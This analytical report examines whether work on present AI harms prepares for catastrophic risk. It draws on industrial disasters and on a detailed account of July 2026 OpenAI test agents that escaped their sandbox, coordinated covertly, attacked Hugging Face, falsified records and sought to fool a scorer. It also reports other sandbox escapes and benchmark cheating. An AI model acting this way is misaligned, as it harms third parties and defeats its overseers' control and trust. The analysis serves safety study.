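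OpenAI gave a fuller explanation in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It had made several changes at once, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that together these changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The automated test results looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery in its release process, and it launched the update.

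Afterwards, OpenAI promised that problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality could block a release, even if the only evidence was indirect measurements or testers' impressions. Until then it had used its tests for hallucination and deception mostly to track progress. It also said it would add tests for flattery, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model early.

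None of this changed how OpenAI checked whether a model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, which was already a separate step. If anything, OpenAI took a rule from its handling of other safety risks and said it would now apply it to everyday behaviour, so that problems there could also stop a launch.

The change matters for autonomy risk because a model that deceives its operators is harder to control, and OpenAI had now committed to treating deception as a reason to hold a model back. However, a check before release comes late for this risk, because a model can do harm while it is still being evaluated, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did.

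### Safety scores that rise with ability

When a company reports that a new model scores better on safety tests, the model may only be more capable. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) called the misleading use of such scores "safetywashing", a term campaigners use more broadly for empty gestures. They combined 26 chat models' results on tests of general ability, such as mathematics and reasoning, into one capability score for each model, weighting the tests to capture as much of the variation between models as possible. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely each safety ranking matched the capability ranking.

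Scores on MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, two common measures of alignment, had rank correlations with capability of 0.79 and 0.62. By comparison, scores on the math sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, have a correlation of about 0.82 with each other. Both alignment measures give higher scores to answers people prefer, and people tend to prefer competent answers.

A high correlation suggests that the score would have risen without the fix, so work to raise it may contribute little to preparation. It does not mean that the fix will fail on a more capable model. The figures are now dated, since one of the most capable models in the comparison was Llama-3 70B.

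More recent studies try to separate safety from ability within each experiment. Domingues and colleagues measured capability and coherence alongside misbehaviour, because fine-tuning can also make a model worse at everything, and a confused answer can look like a malicious one. Such controls help show whether a particular change in behaviour is real, but not whether safety scores rise by themselves from one generation of models to the next. Anthropic's sandbox tests do compare successive models, but Mythos 5.2 may have done better partly because it was more suspicious that it was being tested.

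### Repeating a method on a larger model

Methods have carried over better than trained behaviours. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to correct ten failures in small open models. These included present harms, such as social bias, privacy violations and flattery, and failures closer to autonomy risk, such as deception, power seeking and reward hacking.

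Five agents worked on each failure. An agent would read earlier research, propose a training method and train the model for about half an hour. A separate program then scored the result on three to five benchmarks. The score on each was the share of the possible improvement that the method had achieved:

(new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares. This mean is zero if any benchmark fails to improve, so the agents could not score well by improving on only one. The program also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general ability.

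For all ten failures, the leading method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains held when the researchers applied selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times the size. But when agents worked on a single benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model to get a higher score by chance.

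This is good evidence that a method can carry over, but not that a trained behaviour can, because the researchers trained each larger model afresh. The models were also far smaller than frontier models. In a more realistic experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After training on about 2,400 examples, that early version had an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full training.

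The results do not show whether correcting one failure reduces another that nobody targeted. Chen and colleagues chose unseen benchmarks that tested the same mechanism as the benchmarks the agents had worked on, because a fix for one mechanism may not work on another. Even lying has more than one mechanism, since some models lie under pressure and others lie because a user tells them to.

In the Opus experiment, the agent worked on all ten failures together. A fix for one failure can aggravate another, so the researchers rejected any method that made any of the ten significantly worse. They also watched for a few side effects, such as refusing harmless requests, but other failures could have worsened unnoticed. They did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

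The approach also works only on failures that researchers can already measure. Chen and colleagues point out that a failure may be too rare or minor in today's models for anyone to have built a benchmark for it, and still become dangerous in a more capable model. Other failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, which makes each experiment slow.

For cyber and biological risk, the most relevant of the ten failures is complying with jailbreaks, which are harmful requests that a user disguises to get past a model's refusals. A method that makes a model better at recognizing these requests could stop both a fraudster and someone trying to make a poison. Correcting a model's general character may do much less. Rao and colleagues found that their misaligned model answered innocent questions badly but responded to openly harmful requests much as before, so repairing it would probably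 have done little to keep a terrorist from getting help.

Researchers could use the ten failures to test transfer more directly. They could train a model to correct only its social bias, then check whether deception and power seeking also fall and whether both stay low after more reinforcement learning. If so, training against a present harm would also have reduced autonomy risk.

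## Whether handling small failures prepares organisations for disasters

Even a good technical fix depends on people who notice when it stops working. Staff who deal with small AI failures every week might get better at preventing large ones, but no AI catastrophe has tested this. Oil refineries, emergency agencies and health departments have long experience of small failures, and some have also been through disasters.

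### The accident triangle

In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, published a study of industrial accidents. According to the Open University's *Assessing risk in engineering, work and life*, he drew on about 1,500 organisations and concluded that for every major injury there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents that hurt nobody. Safety trainers usually draw this ratio as a triangle, with the major injury at the top and the injury-free accidents at the bottom.

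Many managers inferred from the triangle that they could reduce major injuries by reducing harmless accidents. If the ratio always holds, a factory that cuts its harmless accidents from 300 to 150 also halves its major injuries. This would be convenient, because harmless accidents are common enough to count every month. *Too many incidents*, a graphic from Arnold Air Force Base in the US, still uses the triangle to explain why people should deal with near misses.

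Fred Manuele, a safety specialist, calls the inference a myth in *Reviewing Heinrich* (2011). Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation* reports that he noticed Heinrich changed the ratio in later editions of his book without explaining why, and that the original files no longer exist, so nobody can check them. Heinrich also attributed 88% of accidents to unsafe acts by people and only 10% to unsafe machines. Manuele thinks this attribution led safety staff to concentrate on careless workers and neglect the systems those workers were part of. In ASSP's *Do You or Your Acquaintances Suffer from Scotosis?*, the consultant Michael Taubitz calls Heinrich's views a "constraint" on people trying to prevent rare but severe accidents.

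Even an accurate ratio would not justify the inference. Suppose that the small failures in a factory have several causes. Let nᵢ be the yearly number of small failures from cause i, and qᵢ the chance that any one of them grows into a disaster. The expected number of disasters a year is then

D = n₁q₁ + n₂q₂ + …

A manager can predict D from the total number of small failures only if q is the same for every cause or the mix of causes never changes.

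In an invented example, a factory has 290 slips and 10 pressure failures a year. Slips never cause disasters, but one in 1,000 pressure failures does, so the factory can expect one disaster a century. Halving the slips would cut total accidents from 300 to 155 but leave the risk of disaster unchanged. Halving the pressure failures would cut the total only to 295, but the factory could then expect one disaster every two centuries.

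Small failures are therefore informative about disasters only when they share a cause.

### The explosion at Texas City

BP ignored this condition at its refineries in the United States. On 23 March 2005, workers at its Texas City refinery were restarting a unit when a distillation tower flooded with hydrocarbons. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *BP America (Texas City) Refinery Explosion*, pressure built up until liquid shot out of a vent stack. The explosions that followed killed 15 workers and injured 180 others, many of them in or around work trailers near the stack.

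On the board's recommendation, BP set up and paid for an independent panel, led by former Secretary of State James Baker, to examine its five US refineries. The panel (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 2007) distinguished personal safety from process safety. Personal safety concerns slips, falls and vehicle accidents, which mostly hurt one worker at a time. Process safety concerns the leaks, corrosion and excessive pressure that can cause a fire or explosion.

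BP had become much better at personal safety. The panel found that the company took its improving injury rates as a sign that process safety was acceptable too, which gave it a "false sense of confidence". The Chemical Safety Board, which unlike the panel investigated the cause of the explosion, reached a similar conclusion. ICIS's *BP Texas City explosion may lead to major changes in process safety* (2007) quotes the Board's finding that most attention went to the injury rate while the process safety programme had "serious deficiencies".

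BP had many other warnings. In the 30 years before the explosion, 23 people had died at the Texas City refinery, and hazardous materials had escaped many times. BP's plant at Grangemouth in Scotland had suffered several process accidents in 2000. The company collected some figures on process safety, but the panel concluded that it had not understood or accepted what they meant. Auditors kept finding the same faults at its refineries, and equipment inspections were overdue. Staff combined the figures from different refineries in reports to senior executives, who could not easily see which refinery was in trouble.

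This gives some support to the view that handling small failures is good preparation for disasters. A leak or an overdue inspection can have the same causes as an explosion. BP succeeded in preventing falls, but it might have prevented the disaster if it had also acted on warnings like these.

There is also some evidence that other work can crowd out process safety. BP's head office had overloaded refinery staff with initiatives, and the panel thought this may have undermined process safety. However, the panel did not single out work on preventing falls as the cause, and it could not determine whether BP had ever deliberately withheld money from safety projects to cut costs.

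The evidence about the regulator is clearer. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had a limited number of inspectors and sent them mainly to workplaces with high injury rates, a measure of small harms. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*, OSHA made only one planned process safety inspection at Texas City, in 1998, although the refinery had fatal accidents between 1985 and 2005. The Chemical Safety Board accepted that inspecting workplaces with high injury rates was important but, as EHS Today's *CSB* (2007) reports, criticised OSHA for failing to enforce its process safety rules at refineries.

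The panel mostly proposed remedies that belong to a dedicated process safety programme. It criticised BP for having no senior leader responsible only for process safety in refining, and recommended separate measures and better audits. The Chemical Safety Board wanted BP to add a process safety expert to its board of directors. But the panel also recommended that BP build enough trust for workers to report problems openly, which would help prevent both falls and explosions. By April 2025 the Chemical Safety Board had closed 25 of its 26 recommendations, according to AIHA's *On 20th Anniversary of Fatal Refinery Disaster, CSB Reflects on Lessons Learned* (2025).

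An AI company that judged the safety of its agents by how polite its chatbot is would repeat BP's mistake. The company would learn more from counting how often its agents use passwords nobody gave them, including when no harm follows.

### Katrina and the focus on terrorism

Emergency planners favour general preparation for a different reason. Under the all-hazards approach, a government builds the abilities it will need in almost any disaster, such as warning, evacuating and supplying people. It then adds plans for the special demands of particular disasters. Buses can evacuate people from a flood or a chemical leak, but only the leak may require an antidote. The approach works when disasters have some of the same consequences, even if their causes differ. The case for resilience to AI risks relies on the same reasoning.

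After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government spent billions of dollars and reorganised its disaster agencies, moving the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) into a new Department of Homeland Security. In August 2005 Hurricane Katrina struck the Gulf Coast and flooded New Orleans. More than 1,500 people died, and tens of thousands went almost a week without essentials, according to *Hurricane Katrina* (2006), a report by the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs.

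The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general, Richard Skinner, found that the department's focus on terrorism had left it unable to deal with the aftermath of Hurricane Katrina. The failures he identified included poor communications, agencies that did not coordinate their work, and emergency supplies that did not arrive where and when people needed them (WUNC, *Report Slams Homeland Response to Katrina*, 2006).

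FEMA's director, Michael Brown, said he had told White House officials several times that his agency was not getting the money or staff it needed inside the new department. His account appears in the additional views attached to the report of the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs. Brown had an interest in blaming others, so the inspector general's finding is better evidence.

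Preparing for a rare kind of attack thus seems to have weakened protection against a hurricane, a familiar kind of disaster on the Gulf Coast. People who work on present harms, rather than those who work on catastrophic risks, fear this kind of crowding out. But Katrina was itself a catastrophe, so the case supports preparing for many kinds of disaster and provides little evidence that handling ordinary storms would have been enough.

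The focus on terrorism does not seem to have prepared the country well even for terrorism. Forecasters had predicted when and where Katrina would strike, and the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs asked how much worse an unannounced disaster would have been, such as a chemical attack in Chicago. A department that could not get supplies to New Orleans would also have struggled after such an attack. But the response to a hurricane is very little evidence of how well the country can prevent attacks, because prevention requires specialists in finding terrorists.

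For AI, Katrina is therefore more relevant to what happens after a cyberattack or outbreak begins than to whether a developer could have stopped its model from helping the attacker.

### Smallpox, Covid-19 and the rewards for preparing

American health departments had already taken part in a narrow programme against terrorism. In December 2002 President George W. Bush announced a plan to vaccinate health workers against smallpox in case an enemy released the virus. The government hoped to vaccinate up to 500,000 people in the first stage, but only about 40,000 received the vaccine. Many health workers worried about side effects, and an Institute of Medicine committee later concluded that the government had never fully explained why the programme was necessary.

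Local health officials complained that the vaccination programme took nurses away from routine services such as immunising children and controlling tuberculosis. In *The Pitfalls of Bioterrorism Preparedness* (2004), Cohen, Gould and Sidel argued that preparing for bioterrorism had wasted public health resources with no evidence of benefit. They were firm opponents of such programmes, and the lack of an attack does not prove that preparing for one was a mistake. Federal bioterrorism money also paid for laboratories and disease tracking that health departments could use in ordinary outbreaks. Still, the vaccination programme relied on the same nurses as routine care, so its budget understated the resources it used.

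General preparedness also has problems, such as being difficult to measure before a disaster. In October 2019 the Global Health Security Index scored 195 countries on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to epidemics. The United States came first and Britain second. Both then had far more Covid-19 deaths per head than New Zealand, which had come 35th.

*Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators, 2022) compared 177 countries and found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and rates of infection or death among the infected. Countries where people trusted their government and one another had lower infection rates. This fits the argument that distrust can make an epidemic harder to contain, although trusting countries may differ from others in many other ways.

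However, the scores may have had some value. Ledesma and colleagues (2023), some of whom had helped create the index, adjusted for countries' age structures and for deaths missing from official Covid-19 figures. *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19 excess mortality* found that countries with higher scores tended to have lower excess mortality. The disagreement shows that, even after a disaster that killed millions of people, the answer depends heavily on how success is measured.

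Governments also had chances to learn from smaller outbreaks. At least 11 high-level panels made recommendations after the 2009 H1N1 influenza pandemic, but governments never implemented most of them, according to the newsletter AI as Normal Technology. A 2019 report from a panel convened by the World Health Organization and the World Bank warned that a respiratory pathogen could kill 50 to 80 million people, and estimated that adequate preparation would cost most countries $1 to $2 per person a year.

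Politicians may be responsible for this neglect partly because they gain little by preparing. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Healy and Malhotra compared federal disaster spending with county-level results in US presidential elections. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief but not on preparedness, even though each dollar of preparedness saved an estimated $15 or so in future damage. A government can therefore become practised at helping victims and still have little incentive to prevent the next disaster. These data come from natural disasters, and voters might judge failures by AI companies differently.

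This is a good reason to protect a preparedness budget from elections, but not necessarily to reserve it for AI. Stockpiles and hospital capacity have the same political problem as specialised work on AI models, because voters who benefit from either will not know that anything was prevented.

Cybersecurity is the closest of these fields to AI, and there too people are better at handling small failures than at preparing for large ones. Narayanan and Kapoor, who write AI as Normal Technology, say the field has kept expected losses from everyday attacks manageable. But they concede that it has no culture of modelling systemic or catastrophic risks, even though they favour ordinary defences as preparation for AI risks. Insurers cannot make up for this, since Lloyd's, the London insurance market, has warned that losses could greatly exceed what the market could absorb. Narayanan and Kapoor think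 the cybersecurity community has the right skills to study an attack on the whole internet but does not seem to find the subject worth thinking about. Decades of practice seem to have given people relevant skills but not much interest in using them on the largest threats.

### What AI companies' grades can add

A comparison of AI companies might show whether those that deal well with present harms are also better prepared for catastrophes. The closest existing comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Seven experts reviewed evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026 on nine companies and graded them in six areas, three of which are relevant here.

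The grade for current harms depends mainly on safety benchmarks, but also on matters such as privacy, serious incidents and military use. Risk assessment covers tests for dangerous capabilities and outside checks on those tests. Existential safety covers a company's plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, its monitoring of its own models, its technical research and its support for outside researchers.

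| Company | Current harms | Risk assessment | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B− | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | D |
| Z.ai | C− | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | C− | F | F |
| Meta | D− | D+ | F |
| DeepSeek | D− | F | F |
| xAI | F | D− | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

Companies' grades for current harms and existential safety tend to go together. The rank correlation is about 0.84, where 1 would mean that both grades put the companies in the same order. But nearly all of this correlation comes from the gap between the top three companies and the other six, which all failed on existential safety even though their grades for current harms ranged from F to C−.

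These six companies rank differently on risk assessment than on current harms. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud did better than Meta on current harms but worse on risk assessment. xAI failed on current harms but did slightly better than Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud on risk assessment. The two kinds of work can evidently develop separately, at least at a low standard.

The index cannot show whether preventing a catastrophe requires work on present harms, because no company in it prepared well for one (the best grade for existential safety was D+).

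Data from nine companies also can't show what causes the pattern. Companies with more staff might do better in both areas without either kind of work helping the other. The experts relied mainly on what companies chose to publish, so a secretive company may do badly in every area. The institute also sent the companies a survey, which five of the nine completed. *It’s ‘kind of jarring’* (Kulp, 2025) reported that an edition from December 2025 had much the same message, with few grades above C. That edition covered eight of the same companies, so it is not an independent test.

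The institute is not neutral either, since it published the 2023 letter calling for a pause. Outside experts did the grading, but they include David Krueger, who initiated the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk. A panel that doubted this risk might have given higher grades for existential safety.

The grade for current harms has a weakness similar to one that BP's investigators found. Reviewers warned that companies can score well on safety benchmarks while their products do serious damage. OpenAI's benchmark results were among the strongest, for example, but the family of Adam Raine is suing the company over its chatbot's alleged role in his death. The Future of Life Institute accepts that its reliance on benchmarks and documented incidents probably understates the extent of harm.

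### Where AI differs from a refinery

A distillation tower behaves much the same from year to year, but a company may replace its AI model within months, so q can rise quickly in the formula for expected disasters even as n falls. Suppose a new model breaks out of its sandbox half as often as the old one, but each break-out is ten times as likely to end in disaster because the new model is better at hacking. The company will record half as many incidents but should expect five times as many disasters. Counting small failures is useful only if the company also keeps estimating what its latest model could do after one.

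AI models can recognise tests and may behave differently during them, so a fall in recorded failures may be misleading. Refinery gauges can also mislead when they break, but the pressure in a refinery does not change because it is being measured. Terrorists choose their methods deliberately, so if a company blocks every route that people have used to misuse its model, a terrorist may look for one that has never produced even a minor incident.

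These differences make routine experience a less reliable guide in AI than in a refinery, and strengthen the case for specialists who look for dangers that have not yet caused small failures. But AI companies have a large advantage over BP, because they can put a model in the same situation thousands of times in a sandbox and change one detail at a time to find out what makes it misbehave. BP could not repeatedly overfill a real tower to find out which mistake would cause an explosion.

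## What the 2026 agent break-ins show

Sandbox tests are safe only if the models stay inside the sandbox. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped during one such test and attacked Hugging Face.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit flaws in software. Each agent had to use one particular flaw to break into a program and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proved it had got in. OpenAI intended the agents to work alone and without internet access. It had switched off some of the safeguards it uses in its products, as it usually does in capability tests.

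Many of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, no model has ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another.

The agents could discuss their tasks because they all fetched software from the same internal service, and they found a way to leave messages there. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what the agents then did. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and the rest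 on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without breaking into anything. But they had read the paper describing the test and concluded that the scorer would check how they got the flag. OpenAI ran no such check, so any agent could have got full marks by handing in the flag. Instead, the agents spent days looking for ways to fool the check, and broke into Hugging Face's servers to look for clues about it. They got in using passwords exposed on the internet and flaws in Hugging Face's software, and they copied four private code repositories. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, Hugging Face said the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that appeared to be related to such tests.

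Accounts of the agents' motive differ. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents were looking for the test's answers, and OpenAI's August report also says they wanted to find the solutions online. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. They had an AI model classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or records of earlier attempts. When it chose one main motive for each agent, it classified about 60% as wanting to understand the scorer and about 30% as wanting solutions or records. The investigators did not check these classifications in detail.

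An agent that studies how to make its cheating look honest poses more of an autonomy risk than one that only steals an answer, because it is practising a skill it could use against its supervisors. Some agents learned to falsify parts of the record of their own actions, and about 7% of the records contain small trials of this. However, the agents were nearly always trying to deceive software, and the investigators found only rare and weak signs that they tried to hide from people.

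The records behind all these findings were so long that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, to read most of them. The investigators warn that it often adopted the agents' point of view and may have made the agents look more impressive and better coordinated than they were.

### How OpenAI found out

OpenAI missed or failed to act on several earlier warnings, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported. In May, agents in training left each other messages and got onto the internet, and one of OpenAI's teams noticed. OpenAI was not checking the reasoning of agents in these tests, but an ordinary security tool monitoring the network raised an alarm on 27 June. Staff traced the activity to agents using the shared service to communicate, and decided the test could continue.

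On 4 July the agents' traffic crashed the service. OpenAI discovered that agents had taken control of it. The company then rebuilt the service and blocked the routes the agents had used, but the leaders responsible for handling incidents still did not know how significant the agents' messages were. The tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

Hugging Face noticed the attack first. Its co-founder Thomas Wolf recalls in ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla* that the security team saw many simultaneous attempts, some of them clumsy, and soon realised that this was not an ordinary human attack. On 16 July the company announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken in. It did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

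OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether its own data was safe. On 19 July another alarm led OpenAI to investigate its agents again. It found Hugging Face passwords in the agents' files, and on 20 July the two companies worked out that they were probably investigating the same incident. By then the attack had been over for a week. Most of the agents had stopped on 12 July, for reasons the investigators could not establish, and Hugging Face had locked out the rest on 13 July.

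Hugging Face also had trouble analysing the attack, because the closed AI models it tried refused to process material about hacking, and it had to switch to an open model. Wijk and colleagues had similar trouble until OpenAI gave them a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without its cyber classifiers. Safeguards against misuse can therefore slow the people responding to an attack, unless developers arrange exceptions beforehand.

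Besides the isolation and monitoring it introduced after the attack, OpenAI has set rules for stopping a test. Staff are expected to pause the activity if the monitoring system pages them and they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI made the estimate after it knew what to look for.

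An incident on 20 September was a more realistic test. California's attorney general, who has sued OpenAI, alleges that an agent escaped its sandbox during training and reached an outside chatbot. According to the complaint, OpenAI detected the escape within minutes, but the training run continued for another two hours before staff intervened. If this is correct, OpenAI had become much faster at noticing an escape but was still slow to stop one.

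### Other incidents

Anthropic's models breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations. SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits* reports that an agent running on Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library. The agent's set-up instructions had referred to a package that did not exist. The malicious package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. The agent used passwords from one of them to enter a security company's systems.

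The UK AI Security Institute similarly recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies.

California's lawsuit, filed on 16 November, alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly reported only 27 of these incidents. The larger figure counts losses of control, which were not necessarily successful attacks. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports that the complaint also describes unauthorised access to foreign government databases containing sensitive health information. No court has tested these allegations. An OpenAI spokesperson says in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* that the lawsuit singles out the company over a problem every major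 AI laboratory has identified.

AI companies disclosed many such incidents weeks or months afterwards, and some only after independent researchers had found them, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. OpenAI published new disclosure rules on 16 September, promising to lean towards transparency even when it is unsure whether an incident matters.

### Familiar faults

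One explanation of these events is that the companies neglected ordinary precautions. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction. It calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable", on the grounds that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

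A prosecutor has an obvious reason to say this, but much of the evidence for it comes from OpenAI's own report. Many agents shared one set of login details, and the service they used gave them an indirect route to the internet. Staff saw the problem in June and let the test continue. Any competent security department would recognise these faults. The remedies SC Media reports are just as familiar: stronger network isolation, narrower permissions, control over who can publish software, and monitoring.

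The July test's incentives were also faulty. Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, examined its scoring with two colleagues. According to Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, they found that an agent unable to solve a task got the same failing grade whether it admitted this or was caught cheating.

Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a failure scores 0, and cheating succeeds with probability s. Failing honestly scores 0 and cheating scores s on average, so an agent that only maximizes its score should cheat even if s is 1%. If an agent caught cheating loses c points, cheating scores s − (1 − s)c on average, which is positive only when s is greater than c/(1 + c). With a penalty of 9 points, cheating would have to succeed more than 90% of the time to beat failing honestly.

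This explains the behaviour only if training has taught the model to pursue scores, and OpenAI found signs that it had. In one training task, an agent that had to recreate a hidden program found a way to copy the original and was rewarded for it. Cheating became more common over the training runs that led to the attack, which fits the experiments in which models rewarded for cheating went on to misbehave elsewhere. Penalising cheating might not have been enough, however, because the agents already believed that the scorer would reject cheats, so they tried to defeat it.

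### New problems

The other explanation is that the agents did things that ordinary security work had not prepared anyone for. OpenAI calls the attack the first known case of a group of automated agents acting offensively without authorisation.

The agents divided up the work. One took over the notes of an earlier agent with the same task, then sent hundreds of assignments to others. Some persuaded agents that had nearly used up their budgets to run experiments that would probably make those agents fail their own tasks, so that the rest could learn from the results.

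The agents also influenced one another. Many noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but one continued because "task impossible, peers doing it". Of the 533 agents that had already been using the message board for some hours, over 90% quickly joined the attack. The investigators found one agent that refused to take part, and none that tried to alert a human. The agents did observe some limits, but inconsistently. When one proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset for access, another vetoed the plan as social engineering, although they would have sent the email from a machine that agents had hacked.

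Persistence made the problem worse. OpenAI found that agents became more likely to join the message board the longer they were allowed to work. Persistence is usually a virtue in people, and customers pay for agents that do not give up.

Even the agents' coordination had partly ordinary origins. OpenAI had trained its models to work together through an official tool, and it believes they then learned to do so through unofficial channels. During one of the research model's training runs, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. The agents sent many messages, but by 13 July they had found no general way past the check they imagined, and Wijk and colleagues could not tell how much of their cooperation had helped and how much had distracted them.

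### Sorting the causes

The two explanations are compatible. The familiar faults explain how the agents could get out, and the newer behaviour explains why one agent's request for help grew into an attack by 700 agents.

| | Causes | Remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary security practice | Shared login details; an indirect route to the internet; alarms that did not lead staff to stop the test | Isolated machines; narrow permissions; several independent barriers; clear authority to stop a test |
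| Known model failures | Rewards for cheating in training; impossible tasks; no extra cost for being caught | Repair or remove broken tasks; penalise cheating in training; monitor agents' reasoning |
| Problems specific to advanced agents | Discovery of unknown flaws; unplanned cooperation; pressure from other agents; days of persistent work; falsified records | Train and test agents in groups; teach them to distrust unverified messages; use strong models to probe the barriers; investigate how motives arise in training |

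Ordinary security would probably have prevented this attack. If OpenAI had stopped the test in June, or properly cut off internet access in July, the agents would not have reached Hugging Face. But security has to meet a much higher standard when models are this capable. OpenAI rebuilt the shared service on 6 July, and the agents found a new way out within two days. A company that repairs one flaw at a time may not keep up, which is why OpenAI now wants several independent barriers.

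Ordinary security, like most resilience work, is not aimed mainly at harms that AI already causes. The first row of the table therefore supports investing in basic security, but it provides little evidence about whether work on discrimination or deepfakes prepares people for autonomy risk.

The second row offers more support for transfer, because the kind of cheating that already harms programmers who use coding assistants also helped to cause the attack. OpenAI had also built protections for customers' everyday use that would have helped, but had not applied them to its research. In preliminary experiments, its coding product's standard instructions and software reduced the agents' tendency to attack outside systems by more than 99%. An automatic reviewer from the same product would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI checked. This is a clear case of work on present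 harms producing useful protections, though it does not show that such work was the only way to develop them.

The third row needs dedicated research, because improving a chatbot's manners doesn't teach anyone how hundreds of agents will behave when they find one another. METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones to find out what motives lay behind the behaviour and how training produced them. It would prefer independent researchers to lead these investigations or at least review them. The July inquiry shows why this work takes specialists. It used about $400,000 worth of computing credits and still didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training.

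### Present harm and catastrophic risk

AI systems have already broken into real organisations without anyone telling them to. These break-ins are present harms, so autonomy risk is no longer only a future concern.

The break-ins were far less severe than a catastrophe. They provide little evidence about biological weapons but more about cyber risk, because OpenAI expects criminals to start using groups of agents deliberately, and such attackers would not stop once they had learned how a test was scored.

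States have begun to sue over both kinds of harm. California is suing over the attack under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws, neither of which is specific to AI. A month earlier, eight other states had sued OpenAI, claiming that ChatGPT coached users to harm themselves or others. State lawyers who learn how to obtain a company's records in one kind of case could use that experience in the other.

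But general laws may be poorly suited to catastrophic risks. California is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, each defendant would owe $200,000, half of what the outside investigators spent on computing credits in six days, though the court might count violations differently. California also wants an order requiring OpenAI to develop and test its models safely, which would probably affect the company far more than the fines.

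## Whether the two compete for attention, money, staff and laws

Work on catastrophic AI risks crowds out work on present harms only if the people doing it would otherwise have worked on present harms, and nobody can observe directly what they would have done. A state lawyer who spends a year on OpenAI's agents cannot spend that year on chatbots that harm children, but she might otherwise have spent it on a tax dispute.

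When a company's budgets for present harms and catastrophic risks both grow, its accounts don't show whether spending on the first reduced or increased spending on the second. Suppose the budget for present harms grows from $10 million to $15 million while the budget for catastrophic risks grows from $10 million to $12 million. If the company would otherwise have raised the catastrophic budget to $14 million, the extra $5 million for present harms displaced $2 million of preparation, and k in the accounting model is 0.4. If the catastrophic budget would otherwise have stayed at $10 million, the work on present harms brought in $2 million for preparation, and k is −0.4.

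Experiments can avoid this problem by treating similar groups of people differently. Researchers have run such experiments on public opinion, but can rarely do so for budgets or laws, where most of the evidence comes from single cases.

### Public concern

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total, each of whom took part in only one. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

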